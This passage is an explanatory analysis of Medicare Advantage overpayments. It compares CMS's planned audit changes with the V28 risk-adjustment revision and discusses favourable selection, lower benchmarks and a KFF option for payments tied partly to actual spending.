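The $9 billion is CMS's own estimate of what it might collect, as EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports, and it depends on a rule that is not final. V28 probably had a larger effect. If coding of about 4% is worth $22 billion, then by a rough calculation the 8.7 points that V28 removed are worth $40 billion to $50 billion a year, far more than the $9 billion.

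Changing the formula also works sooner than auditing. It applies to every member before the government pays, and nobody has to collect records or go to court over a sample. It reduces the reward for finding extra diagnoses, true or false, while an audit can recover money only for unsupported ones.

The disadvantage of dropping a condition is that the formula loses information. If the condition really does raise costs, insurers receive too little for the people who have it and have a reason to avoid them. An insurer that never exaggerated loses the payment along with one that did. Audits can tell the two apart, and they are still necessary for the conditions that remain, because without them an insurer could report heart failure in patients who don't have it.

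Insurers warn that lower payments will lead to worse benefits, but so far the effect seems limited. An analysis of V28's first two years, cited by KFF, found that benefit cuts and higher charges amounted to 17% to 24% of the expected reduction in payments.

None of these remedies addresses favourable selection, the largest part of the $76 billion. To reduce it, CMS could add information to the formula, such as prescriptions, so that it predicts costs better, or Congress could lower the *benchmarks*, the local limits from which CMS calculates payments. Lower benchmarks would correct the average but would still overpay for some members and underpay for others. KFF also describes an option in which insurers whose members cost much less than predicted would pay into the programme, and those with unexpectedly expensive members would receive more. Payments would then depend partly on actual spending,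 so a high score would be worth less to an insurer whose members turn out to cost little.
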